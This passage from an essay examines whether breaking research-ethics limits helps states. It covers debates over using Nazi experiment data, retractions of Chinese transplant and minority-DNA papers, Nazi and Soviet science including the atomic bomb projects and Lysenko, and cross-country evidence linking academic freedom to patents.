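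Weapons research is different because a state can use a result for decades without disclosing it. A secret programme could therefore have gained a real advantage from experiments on prisoners without the public record showing it. Hill's report became public only because the United States later declassified it, and historians still cannot say which American work, if any, depended on the Japanese data.

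## Whether data from abusive experiments can be used

What a state gains by breaking ethical limits depends on how people can later use the results. Doctors and ethicists have argued for decades over whether to use the records of the Nazi experiments. They often treat three separate questions as one: whether the data are reliable, whether it is right to use them, and whether other scientists will accept work that relies on them.

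A scientist can find data from abusive experiments credible and still oppose using them. Robert Pozos, the physiologist who defended the Dachau cooling data, eventually decided that they were credible but that scientists should not use them. Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, did not separate the two judgments. The Los Angeles Times article *Can Evil Beget Good?* (October 1988) quotes him asking of such data, "how can anyone believe it? How can anyone want to believe it?" We can answer his first question by checking the measurements, but the second is a matter of conscience.

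For forty years most scientists who came across the data raised neither question in print, and the argument about ethics began only a generation after the data had been accepted. By 1988, at least 45 research articles had drawn on or cited Nazi experiments, most of them about hypothermia. The physiologist G. W. Molnar wrote the earliest, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1946, and mentioned no moral difficulty. In 1955 a team at Children's Hospital in Washington cited the Dachau results at length in an article on cooling patients for heart surgery, and urged colleagues to look through more of the captured German documents. Caplan (2021) writes in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* that the armed forces of many countries also used the data.

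### Using what nothing else can replace

John Hayward, the Canadian who used the Dachau cooling curve to test survival suits, disliked the data but thought ignoring them would be "equally bad". According to NOVA Online, the journalist Kristine Moe, who interviewed him, proposed in 1984 that scientists use Nazi findings only where they are clearly valid and no other source exists.

Those who favor using the data assume that the victims' suffering is over and that using the data adds nothing to it, while refusing could let someone die today. Baruch Cohen defends this position with the analogy of a surgeon who murders one patient and removes his heart, when a second patient will die without a transplant. Throwing the heart away would not help the dead man, so Cohen thinks the hospital should use it. The analogy is a good argument that benefiting from a crime differs from committing it. But the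 heart would very probably save a particular patient, and Cohen admits that the Nazi data offer much less certainty. He also suggests that the worse the experiment was, the more those who use its data should have to prove.

Moe's conditions are stricter than they look because meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. Volunteers or accident records can confirm that a finding is valid, but they also provide another source for it. If nobody can repeat an experiment, its finding is irreplaceable but hard to trust. Most of the Dachau data fail one condition or the other. Saul Krugman's work at Willowbrook came closest to meeting both.

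### Refusing to use it

Abraham Foxman of the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organization, said that using the data legitimized the crime. Jay Katz, a physician who taught at Yale Law School, thought it impossible to both repudiate an evil and benefit from it. He wanted the experiments republished in full, so that nobody could deny them, but wanted scientists never to use the data again. Pozos came to a similar view, arguing that using the data reinforces the Nazi belief that some people are worth less than others.

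Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, explain how using the data might make someone complicit. A scientist who relies on the data may seem to endorse how the doctors got them, and one who says nothing about their origin fails to denounce it. Complicity also depends on how closely a person is connected with the crime, and that connection is slight for a patient who benefits from a treatment but closer for a researcher who chooses to work with the data.

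*The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* takes the opposite view, defending vaccines that depend on cell lines from aborted foetuses. It argues that a causal link to a past wrong does not make present research unethical, and that a large enough benefit makes using the results a duty. The complicity argument seems weaker against a researcher who names and condemns the crime than against one who cites data from Dachau like data from any other laboratory.

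The lack of consent is a harder objection to answer. The victims never agreed to the experiments or to later scientists' use of the records. Farahani and Janhonen describe a proposal by a scholar named Quinn, who ties dignity to control over one's own life and would give control of the data to the victims or their families. But those people disagree about whether to use it. A former Dachau prisoner with two friends who had been through Rascher's experiments saw no reason not to use the results. Susan Vigorito, whom Josef Mengele experimented on at Auschwitz when she was three, objected even to the word "data" and said she was the real data. Pozos reports that only a small number of Dachau survivors favoured use.

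Even people who oppose using the data have trouble avoiding them. Relman turned down Pozos's plan to republish the Dachau figures with a commentary. His journal then printed Berger's long critique of the same experiments in 1990, and a reader complained in a letter that the journal had published the very data it wanted to ban. Her complaint had some merit, because nobody can show that measurements are bad without discussing them. Katz's position allows such discussion, because he objected to building on the data but not to printing them.

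### Using it and saying where it came from

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan took a middle position in a 1988 newspaper column. He would have let scientists use the data if they explained its source and condemned the experiments, but he wanted the data to be hard to find and the Nazi doctors to get no credit. "The prevention of a death outweighs the protection of a memory," he wrote. By 2021 he was more worried that such findings become part of ordinary medical knowledge and everyone forgets their source. He also rejected national security as an excuse for using them, though it was probably the most common excuse in practice.

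Some people who favour acknowledgement go further and say that using the results gives meaning to the victims' deaths. Farahani and Janhonen object that this values the victims for their usefulness as research subjects, which is how the experimenters valued them. That objection seems right, but it counts against only one reason for using the data. They would permit some uses if a board under UNESCO that included representatives of the victims approved them. An applicant would have to show that the work was likely to produce some minimum number of quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long people live with how healthy they are. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate this for data of doubtful accuracy.

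### Would a ban have deterred anyone?

One argument for refusing to use the data is that if scientists learn that others will use their findings no matter how they obtained them, some may decide that abusive experiments are worth doing. Farahani and Janhonen present this as a reason to judge the general rule on using such data by its effects, even if a single use would do more good than harm.

A rule against citing data from abusive experiments probably would not have stopped the wartime ones. Rascher wanted Himmler's favour and a post at a German university, and no foreign editor could have denied him either. The air force wanted to save its pilots. The doctors expected Germany to win, or at least had no reason to consider how American physiologists would treat their figures in 1988. The American government gave the scientists of Unit 731 immunity from prosecution in return for their data.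 Refusing that bargain would have hurt them far more than a journal's refusal to cite them, but a government in an arms race would find it hard to promise to ignore useful data.

A ban should work better on researchers who depend on publication. A surgeon who needs articles in English-language journals for promotion knows in advance that a ban could hurt their chances. But the ban can prevent abuse only if the wish to publish is one of the reasons for it.

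### The phosgene report

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency was drafting a study of phosgene, a poisonous gas that chemical companies use to make plastics and pesticides. The consultants who prepared the draft included results from wartime experiments in occupied France, where a German doctor named Bickenbach had exposed prisoners to the gas to look for a way to protect against it. Cohen reports that there were 52 prisoners, four of whom died, while Time puts the number of prisoners at 40.

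Twenty-two of the agency's scientists wrote to its head, Lee Thomas, to express concern, though they could not agree on whether such data should ever be used. Within three days Thomas banned the data from the report, saying he couldn't think of a situation in which the agency would want to use them.

Some of the scientists objected that using the data would debase the agency, and others said the data were poor. Bickenbach had not recorded the prisoners' sex or weight, or how he measured the fluid in their lungs. Todd Thorslund, a vice president of the consulting firm, replied that the dose in the air mattered far more than sex or weight. He added that the prisoners' bad health was no drawback, because data from weak subjects would lead to a cautious limit, and the agency wanted to protect the most vulnerable people. This is a reasonable answer about the prisoners, but it does not explain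 how Bickenbach measured the fluid in their lungs, so we still cannot tell how much harm a given dose did.

The chemist Alan Nixon objected to the ban, arguing that the data might save lives, and a letter in The Scientist attacked him for it. Cohen made the same objection and called Thomas's decision "stupid". A refusal to use data is itself an ethical limit, and the people who refuse bear the loss. In this case they may have lost nothing, because the agency also had animal experiments and could look at the medical records of workers exposed by accident. Cohen concedes that nobody knew whether the prisoners' results would have changed the estimate.

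### The Pernkopf atlas

Eduard Pernkopf's atlas of anatomy is a harder case for surgeons, because nobody seriously doubts that its drawings are accurate. Pernkopf was a committed Nazi who ran the anatomy institute in Vienna and became dean of the medical school in 1938. The institute received the bodies of at least 1,377 people executed under Nazi rule, and his artists probably drew some of them.

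In 1997 the University of Vienna wrote to libraries that owned the atlas to warn them of this possibility, and let each library decide "whether and in what way" readers should use it. *Body of evidence* describes how one medical library took its copies out of general circulation, moved them to its history collection and later used them to teach students about ethics.

Pernkopf's atlas shows the small nerves in unusual detail, though many surgeons would be content with a newer one. In 2014 Susan Mackinnon, a nerve surgeon in St Louis, was operating on a patient with severe leg pain and could not find the nerve causing it until she consulted the atlas. Troubled by having used it, she and her colleagues sought advice from, among others, Joseph Polak, a rabbi who had survived the Bergen-Belsen camp as a child. Polak concluded that Jewish law would allow a surgeon to use the drawings to help a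 patient, as long as everyone was told what they were. His answer became part of the Vienna Protocol of 2017, which gives guidance on handling the remains of possible Jewish victims and pictures of them.

The protocol's reasoning is similar to that in Caplan's column, but it is easier to apply to an atlas than to the Dachau figures. A surgeon can quickly check a drawing's accuracy against the body on the table. The benefit goes to one patient, who can be told about the atlas and can refuse its use. This gives little support to the idea that abuse brings an advantage, because anatomists with enough time and skilled artists can make equally good drawings from the bodies of people who chose to donate them.

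### Transplants from executed prisoners

The modern cases give a better test of whether exclusion works. For many years China allowed hospitals to transplant organs from executed prisoners, and its surgeons published their results abroad. In 2019 Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist in Sydney, and her colleagues examined 445 English-language studies of heart, liver and lung transplants in mainland China, published between 2000 and 2017. According to Futurism's summary, the studies covered 85,477 transplants. It reports that 92.5% of the studies did not state whether the organs came from executed prisoners and 99% did not state whether the donors had consented, although 73% claimed approval from an ethics committee.

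Those figures are compatible, because a committee can approve a study of organ recipients without asking about the people the organs came from. Readers also could not rely on a paper's denial that organs came from prisoners. Rogers and her colleagues found 19 papers that made this denial but covered 2,688 transplants carried out before 2010, when China had no voluntary donation programme.

Before the 2019 study, Caplan, Rockman and Turka had announced that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* would not consider transplant papers without proof that the donor had consented freely. After the study, other journals began retracting papers. *Retraction* (2019), an early case, reports that the authors said none of the organs in their study came from executed prisoners, but gave the editors of *PLOS ONE* no consent forms or other documents to support this.

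Journals have since been slow to retract the papers. By October 2025 they had retracted 44 of the 445, about one in ten, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). At least 17 others still carried expressions of concern that editors had attached in 2019 or 2020. Rogers's team had not contacted the journals after publishing its study. Retractions sped up only after Simone Francis, a volunteer with a campaign group, wrote to each journal in late 2024 and 2025. One Elsevier journal retracted eight liver studies in one day.

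More retractions followed in 2026. In July, the editors of *Transplant International* withdrew a 2015 paper on emergency liver transplants in Guangzhou. They explain in *Retraction* (2026) that neither the authors nor their hospital had answered repeated requests for details of the donors, but they raise no doubts about the results. In August, *Molecular Oncology* withdrew a 2012 paper from Shanghai and Jinan. All its transplants predated voluntary donation, and the editors report in *RETRACTION* (2026) that several of its graphs contained duplicated data, which made the paper unreliable as well as unethical. Most of these papers were retracted because of where the organs came from.

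Editors in these cases retract papers because evidence of consent is missing, so some of the retracted papers may describe donors who did consent. Retracting such papers harms honest researchers. Surgeons elsewhere probably lose little, because hospitals with voluntary donors perform the same operations and can study them.

The retractions have been a weak deterrent. In the two cases from 2026, they came 11 and 14 years after publication, long after the authors had benefited from the papers. More importantly, hospitals took the organs to treat patients and earn fees, and the papers were a by-product. *Red Flags Part 2* (2026), from ETAC, the campaign group to which Francis belongs, traced the careers of doctors whom an earlier peer-reviewed study had linked to the removal of organs from donors who were not yet properly dead. Its author, Cook, reports in *Doctors Linked to Unethical Organ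 Procurements Remain Active Across China* (2026) that more than a hundred are still practising. One of them, Dong Nianguo, is among China's leading heart surgeons and was once a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania.

ETAC is an advocacy group that wants sanctions, but its finding about careers is consistent with the slow pace of the retractions. Exclusion may still have helped as part of wider pressure on China. China announced that it would stop using prisoners' organs from 2015, after years of criticism from foreign surgeons and journals, although campaigners dispute how much practice changed.

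### DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans

Yves Moreau, an engineer and geneticist at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has run a similar campaign over genetic research. Many Chinese studies analyse DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities to help police identify people. He told Retraction Watch (2020) that more than 100 papers on Tibetan and Muslim minorities had at least one author from the Chinese police. He doubts that people under heavy surveillance can freely refuse to give blood, even if they sign a consent form.

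Some of the papers had simpler faults. In one case from 2020, the corresponding author admitted that the study had never had the ethics approval it claimed. The Intercept (2021) reports that *Human Genetics* retracted a study of DNA from across China after a two-year campaign by Moreau, and that three of its authors, including both lead authors, agreed to the retraction. The largest batch came in 2024, when a journal owned by the American publisher Wiley withdrew 18 papers at once (Zhou, 2024, *Due to Ethics Concerns, US Journal Retracts 18 Genetics Studies*). Moreau had first written to the journal's editor in March 2021, according to The Independent, and more than 50 papers in other journals were still under investigation. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent* credits his work with 30 retractions since 2019 and says that another 96 forensic genetics papers have been questioned.

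Moreau wants journals to deny these researchers the credit of international publication. Losing that credit could matter to a university geneticist but matters much less to the police, who can keep matching DNA samples against their database after a journal retracts the paper describing it.

### What exclusion costs, and who can ignore it

Excluded researchers lose several things that are hard to replace. Scientists abroad stop checking their work. In 2017, an anonymous commenter on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, noticed the duplicated graphs in the Shanghai liver study. Foreign hospitals and laboratories may also stop training excluded researchers or sharing data with them. And once editors have caught a group making false claims about consent, they have reason to doubt its other claims, including true ones.

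These costs have been modest so far, because editors have acted late and on a minority of the papers. A country that abuses people in open medical research should expect to lose some credibility and some partners, but there is no evidence from the transplant or DNA cases that it would lose enough to fall behind.

A state doing military research in secret has no need to publish its results. Pozos imagines a dictatorship that tests nerve gas antidotes on condemned prisoners. Its scientists trained in the United States and Europe, attend international meetings and read the latest research online. An American military doctor obtains their secret report, sees that twenty people died and that the data look reliable, and has to decide what to do with it.

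Such a state can read everyone else's research and contribute nothing. If it wants to know whether an antidote works or what dose kills, it can repeat the experiment itself, so it needs outside critics less. The United States bought Unit 731's data, so other governments may not even refuse the results. Secrecy would still hide the state's mistakes. It would also have trouble keeping this up in a field that advances through the work of many laboratories, because its researchers could not openly discuss their work with anyone who might improve it. But being shut out of journals would do very little harm to its work on a narrow question with an immediate military use.

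## Science under Nazi and Soviet rule

Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union competed at the scientific frontier while ignoring ethical limits that their democratic rivals mostly kept. They are therefore a test of whether regimes with fewer limits do better science, and their record is mixed. German engineers built the first ballistic missile and Soviet engineers launched the first satellite, but Germany drove out many of its best scientists and the Soviet Union banned genetics.

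To interpret the Nazi and Soviet record, we have to separate the effects of ruthless methods from those of political repression and funding. Only the ruthless methods, such as working prisoners to death, count as freedom from ethical limits. Political repression is a separate factor because a government could drop every rule on research methods without dismissing any professors.

### The dismissals of 1933

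On 7 April 1933, a little over two months after the Nazis took power, a new law expelled Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which employed most professors. Having one Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost about 15% of their researchers.

The economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to measure how much good professors matter to their students. This is normally hard to measure because the best students go to the best departments and might have done well anywhere. The Nazi law changed some departments suddenly, for reasons unrelated to their students. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin five of its 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none.

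In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He rated each department by citations to articles its professors published from 1925 to 1932. He then compared how students fared before and after the dismissals in departments that lost strong professors and in those that did not. When a department's rating fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by about 13 percentage points, against an average of 24%. The chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by about 10 points, against an average of 19%.

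The dismissed mathematicians made up 18% of the profession but had received 47% of its citations. Universities were slow to replace them, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary. In 1934 the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how the subject was doing there without its Jewish influence, and Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more.

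*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings and equipment to wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, but the department later recovered.

Waldinger found in *Peer Effects in Science* that professors who kept their posts did not become less productive when good colleagues in their department left, though the quality of their co-authors did affect their output. Departments declined mainly because they later hired weaker people. A regime could therefore expel its best scientists and notice little for several years, while the loss built up among students and future staff.

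All the departments compared in these studies were under the same dictatorship and were equally free to ignore ethics. The studies therefore isolate the effect of losing scientists, but cannot show whether that freedom helped those who stayed.

### What the émigrés took with them

Many of the dismissed scientists moved to countries that were soon at war with Germany. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) measured the effect on American chemistry, where patents are a fairly good record of new work. It compared technical fields in which émigré chemists held patents with fields in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

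Only 26 of the dismissed chemists came to work in the United States. In a 2013 draft, Moser and colleagues explain that the émigrés had this effect by drawing new inventors into their fields. Most of these new inventors had never patented in any of the chemical fields studied. Inventors already working in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive.

The émigrés might have picked fields that were about to grow quickly. To check, the economists looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have been choosing with America in mind. The estimate rose to 71%, but it fell when the economists allowed for differences in how fast fields were growing before 1933, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

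America was already catching up when the émigrés arrived. Heinze, Jappe and Pithan (2019), in *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?*, used Nobel prizes to date the start of North America's rise to the 1920s. Von der Heyden, Heinze and colleagues (2025), in *Decline of German and rise of North-American hegemony in science*, found that Germany dominated Nobel nominations in physics and chemistry until 1933, and the United States from 1934. They also blame Germany's decline on its rigid universities, where senior professors controlled their juniors and resisted new fields. Hitler probably sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

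### Why Germany had no atomic bomb

Refugees such as Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Hans Bethe were central to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Their role does not by itself prove that Germany had no bomb because it had expelled the people who could have made one.

Money better explains Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the German project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars, roughly 500 times as much at the 1940 exchange rate. Fewer than a thousand scientists worked on the German project, according to DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*, while the American project employed half a million people.

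Germany could have spent more on an atomic bomb. Its V-2 rocket program cost about 2 billion marks, which strained the German economy roughly as much as the Manhattan Project strained the American one. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but might barely have managed to build a few plutonium bombs if it had started a large project by about mid-1940. Germany had just defeated France then, and its leaders saw no need for such a weapon.

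The expulsions mattered most at the start of work on the atomic bomb. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few days how such a bomb could function. Their memorandum gave the Allied governments a reason to fund the work. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent. Popp and colleagues think the physicists who had stayed were more than capable of it, but the army never asked them and none of them volunteered. Nazi campaigns against "Jewish physics" probably discouraged such work. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German project, later complained that interest in atomic physics had been negligible in Germany from 1933 to 1939.

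The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with what they had, which Popp and colleagues dispute. Both sides rely on conversations among ten interned German scientists that British officers secretly recorded in 1945. Walker reports in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that one of them, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, said they had failed because they had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Another, Erich Bagge, called this absurd. The Atomic Heritage Foundation finds little evidence that Heisenberg sabotaged the work. Heisenberg said that in spring 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men. He may have had several reasons, but promising Hitler a weapon and failing to deliver it would have been dangerous.

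No ethical rule held back the German bomb project, so we can learn little from it about how much such rules slow research. The V-2 rocket is a better test of whether ruthlessness helps research. A fairly small group of engineers developed it, and prisoners then built more than 600 a month to the finished design. About 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the rocket, and a third of them died. Their labour gave Germany more rockets but did not make the rockets more advanced, and their aim remained poor.

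### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, only four years after the United States, although it was poorer and had lost some 27 million people in the war. American intelligence had estimated in 1946 that it might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis and joined the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied its design for their first bomb. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that he saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated one to two years in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a 1950 newspaper report. Soviet physicists later published the secret record because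 former intelligence officers were taking credit for the bomb. The physicists agreed that the spies had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but said they still had to solve many problems themselves.

The project also needed money and uranium. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, started in November 1942 with a small laboratory, four grams of radium and 30,000 rubles. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a top priority and put Lavrenty Beria, his former secret police chief, in charge. Soviet troops had found over 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. Yuli Khariton, the chief bomb designer, later said this saved about a year.

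Prisoners and deported people mined uranium for the Soviet atomic project. Zhores Medvedev describes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* how the police sent deported Crimean Tatars to a new uranium works in Central Asia and searched the labour camps for geologists, chemists and mechanics. By August 1945 the works had 2,295 prisoners.

The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* suggests that prison labour may explain the speed of the project better than espionage does, and refers to "millions" of prisoners. That number is hard to believe, because the whole camp system held about 2.5 million people at its peak around 1950, and most of them worked in other construction, mining and logging. But prisoners did build much of the first plutonium plant, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals.

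The United States built its plutonium plant at Hanford with paid workers, who were free to quit. The site was remote and unpleasant, and so many left that the contractor hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average workforce of 22,500. Beria's prisoners could not leave, which must have helped him. Even so, the Americans had a reactor running about 19 months after they began acquiring the land, while the first Soviet plutonium reactor took more than two years. Paid workers could therefore build such a plant quickly, though the gap is not a measure of how efficient forced labour was, because Soviet builders also had less machinery and a ruined economy.

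Disregard for workers' safety saved the Soviet bomb project time more directly. Early in 1949 the metal tubes that held the uranium in the Chelyabinsk reactor corroded, and the country did not have enough uranium for a second load. Managers had workers remove the radioactive uranium pieces and sort them by hand to find ones they could reuse. Kurchatov joined in and received a heavy dose of radiation. A government that protected its workers would have had to wait for more uranium or find a slower method, which might have delayed the bomb test by months.

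### Designers in prison

Soviet police also ran prisons, known to inmates as *sharashkas*, where captive engineers and scientists designed weapons and equipment. The first opened around 1930, after the police arrested many engineers on accusations of sabotage. Two of those engineers, Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitri Grigorovich, designed the I-5 fighter there within months. Beria took over the police in 1938, found that many of the country's best designers were already imprisoned, and expanded the system.

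The prison bureaus produced good aircraft. Andrei Tupolev, the leading Soviet aircraft designer, developed the Tu-2 bomber in one. Vladimir Petlyakov began the design that became the Pe-2, a fast dive bomber, and Soviet factories made more than 11,000 of them. Prisoners at Marfino, near Moscow, later worked on secure telephones for Stalin. One of them, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, based his novel *The First Circle* on Marfino.

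The prison design bureaus recovered some of the talent lost to the arrests, but there is no sign that coercion led these men to design better aircraft than they would have if they had stayed free. The prisoners ate much better than others in the camps, and a successful aircraft could earn them their freedom. Most, however, were doing the same work as before their arrest. Tupolev had already built up a large design office, and one of his aircraft had flown from Moscow to the United States over the North Pole in 1937, a few months before his arrest.

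The arrests seriously harmed Soviet rocketry. Sergei Korolev worked at a state rocket institute in Moscow whose leaders, Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, had been developing the rockets that soldiers later nicknamed Katyusha. The police shot both men in January 1938. They arrested Korolev that June and sent him to a gold mine in the far north-east, where he nearly died. In 1940 they moved him to a sharashka, and they did not free him until 1944. By then Germany was mass-producing the V-2, and one of Korolev's first tasks after the war was to copy it.

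His great successes came later, when he was free and had a large budget. His team launched Sputnik in October 1957, four months before the first American satellite, and put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, ten months before the first American reached orbit.

### Lysenko and the ban on genetics

Officials could not easily dispute whether an aircraft flew or crashed, so a designer's claims were soon tested, but claims about crops were easier to protect. Trofim Lysenko, a Ukrainian agronomist, became famous in the late 1920s for vernalization, or chilling damp seed so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring. The effect was real and already known, but Lysenko claimed that it would greatly increase harvests. He went on to argue that plants could inherit changes caused by their surroundings, and he rejected genes altogether. He promised results in two or three years, when conventional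 breeding might take ten.

Lysenko owed his rise to political support rather than evidence. Stalin publicly applauded him in 1935, and in 1938 Lysenko became president of the national academy of agricultural sciences. Its founding president, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, had built one of the world's largest seed collections and opposed Lysenko's ideas. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Several geneticists then recanted in public. Universities dismissed others and rewrote their courses, and laboratories destroyed their stocks of fruit flies.

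The ban lasted about 16 years, during which biologists elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA and began to work out the genetic code. A few Soviet geneticists kept working in institutes run by physicists. Lysenko lost his protection only when Nikita Khrushchev, who also admired him, fell from power in October 1964. By then the Soviet Union had failed to train almost a generation of geneticists.

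The damage to farming is harder to measure, because collective farms, low investment and bad weather also kept harvests down. Lysenko did not cause the famine of 1932–33, which came before he had much power, but he did waste a great deal of effort. He judged vernalization largely by questionnaires sent to collective farms, whose managers had strong reasons to report success. In 1936 the plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov and two colleagues published the results of several years of trials in which vernalized wheat yielded about the same as untreated wheat, but farms continued to treat their seed.

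Lysenko also opposed the inbreeding used to make hybrid maize, while American farmers were switching to hybrids and getting much larger harvests. In 1948, Stalin ordered belts of trees across the dry southern plains. Lysenko had foresters plant the trees in dense clusters, on the theory that members of the same species do not compete with each other, and most of them died.

Looser ethics in Soviet biology did not cause any of this. The geneticists needed permission to disagree, which a government can give without relaxing any rule on how researchers treat people.

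### Why physics and mathematics did better

Physics and mathematics flourished under the same regime. Andrei Kolmogorov put probability theory on its modern foundations in 1933, and six Soviet physicists won Nobel prizes between 1958 and 1964. Soviet mathematicians were so strong that when many of them moved to the United States after 1991, American mathematicians in the same fields published less. Borjas and Doran, whose study Moser and colleagues cite, suggest that the newcomers competed with the Americans for journal space and other resources.

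The terror reached these fields too. Some mathematicians who lost their posts in Germany had gone to the Soviet Union between 1934 and 1936, but *Mathematicians going east* (2018) reports that this migration stopped in 1937, the year of the Great Purge. One refugee, Fritz Noether, had found a post in Siberia. Soviet police arrested him in 1937 and shot him in 1941. The physicist Lev Landau, who later won a Nobel prize, spent a year in prison and got out only because another eminent physicist, Pyotr Kapitsa, vouched for him.

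After the war, though, the Soviet government needed physicists too much to let the party tell them what to believe. In 1949 officials were preparing a conference to condemn "idealist" physics, as the 1948 meeting had condemned genetics, but they called it off. According to a story physicists told later, Kurchatov had warned Beria that without relativity and quantum mechanics there would be no bomb. Mathematicians were protected for different reasons. They needed little equipment, and party officials rarely had a reason to care which theorems were true.

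### The cost of secrecy

Every country that builds nuclear weapons keeps secrets, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union extended secrecy to much of ordinary government. In *Secret Leviathan*, an economic history based on Soviet archives, Harrison argues that secrecy made the regime safer but, past a certain point, made the state less capable. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, *Authoritarian Workshop Book Talk with Mark Harrison* (2023), secrecy made routine dealings harder and encouraged officials to put off decisions. It also left the Soviet elite badly informed about their own country.

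After the Soviet government tightened its secrecy laws in 1947, the location of a labour camp was a state secret, and Harrison reports that camp officials worried they might commit a crime by giving their address to a bank or a supplier. In secret police files from Lithuania, he found that about a third of the paperwork existed to keep track of secret papers.

These are administrative costs and do not measure how much secrecy slowed Soviet laboratories. Secrecy probably hurt research at least as much as it hurt administration, since a scientist who cannot read about another institute's failed experiment may repeat it.

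### Projects with a known goal

By the time Stalin put large resources into the bomb, the Americans had shown that it would work, and Fuchs had told him how. Korolev's first big rocket project also started from a German rocket that already flew. When the goal is this clear, a dictator can take engineers and materials from the rest of the economy, expose workers to dangers that another country would forbid, and tell fairly quickly whether the project has succeeded.

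Only the disregard for workers' lives depends on ignoring ethical limits. The Manhattan Project also took enormous resources from the rest of the economy, and it did so with paid workers and before anyone knew a bomb was possible.

Open-ended research depends more than copying does on scientists being free to tell a superior he is wrong. If nobody yet knows which idea will work, an official who backs the wrong one needs to hear about it early, and frightened scientists are unlikely to tell him. Copying avoids that problem but keeps the copier behind. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, which American customers had been using for years.

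The Soviet leadership could not always concentrate its resources either, even on a goal as clear as landing on the Moon. It divided the work and money among rival design bureaus. Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's best designer of rocket engines, disagreed about fuel, and Korolev held Glushko partly responsible for his own arrest in 1938. Glushko did not build the engines for Korolev's Moon rocket, the N1, which failed in all four of its test launches.

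## Political freedom and scientific output, and the case of China

Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are only two cases, and wars, budgets and individual rulers shaped both. Studies that compare many countries can average out some of these influences. But they can also confuse the effect of freedom with the effect of wealth, because free countries tend to be rich, and rich countries do more research whatever their politics.

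### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) compared 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. When a country's academic freedom was one standard deviation higher, it had 41% more patent applications two years later. Its patents also drew 29% more citations from other patents, a rough sign of quality, when measured after five years.

The freedom scores come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks more than 2,000 experts, mostly academics, to rate countries for each year since 1900. The experts judge whether scholars can choose their own research, exchange findings and criticize the government, whether universities run themselves, and whether campuses are free of political surveillance. The institute combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1. One standard deviation is about a third of that scale, so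 the 41% is the effect of a large change. Between 2011 and 2021, the United States' score fell by 0.15 and Turkey's by 0.43.

The main estimate compares each country with itself over time, after removing worldwide trends. A country's permanent advantages therefore cannot explain the result, but other changes that coincided with changes in its political freedom could.

The researchers chose a two-year lag because research takes time to lead to patents. But the estimate is almost the same with any lag from zero to four years. If freedom works by changing what scientists do, it should affect patents in the same year less than patents a few years later. Freedom and patenting both change slowly, so the data can't clearly show which changed first. The citation results fit better with an effect of freedom on research, because that estimate grows as the lag gets longer.

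### Is the effect causal?

To better judge whether academic freedom affects patenting, Audretsch and colleagues used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes academic freedom and could affect patents only through that change. Researchers use it to predict each country's academic freedom, then check whether higher predicted freedom goes with more patents. If it does, the link is less likely to come from some third factor.

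The estimated gain in patents ranged from 37% to 61% across four instruments. Two measured how democratic the country had been, either five years earlier or over the previous ten years, and the other two measured its academic freedom over the same periods.

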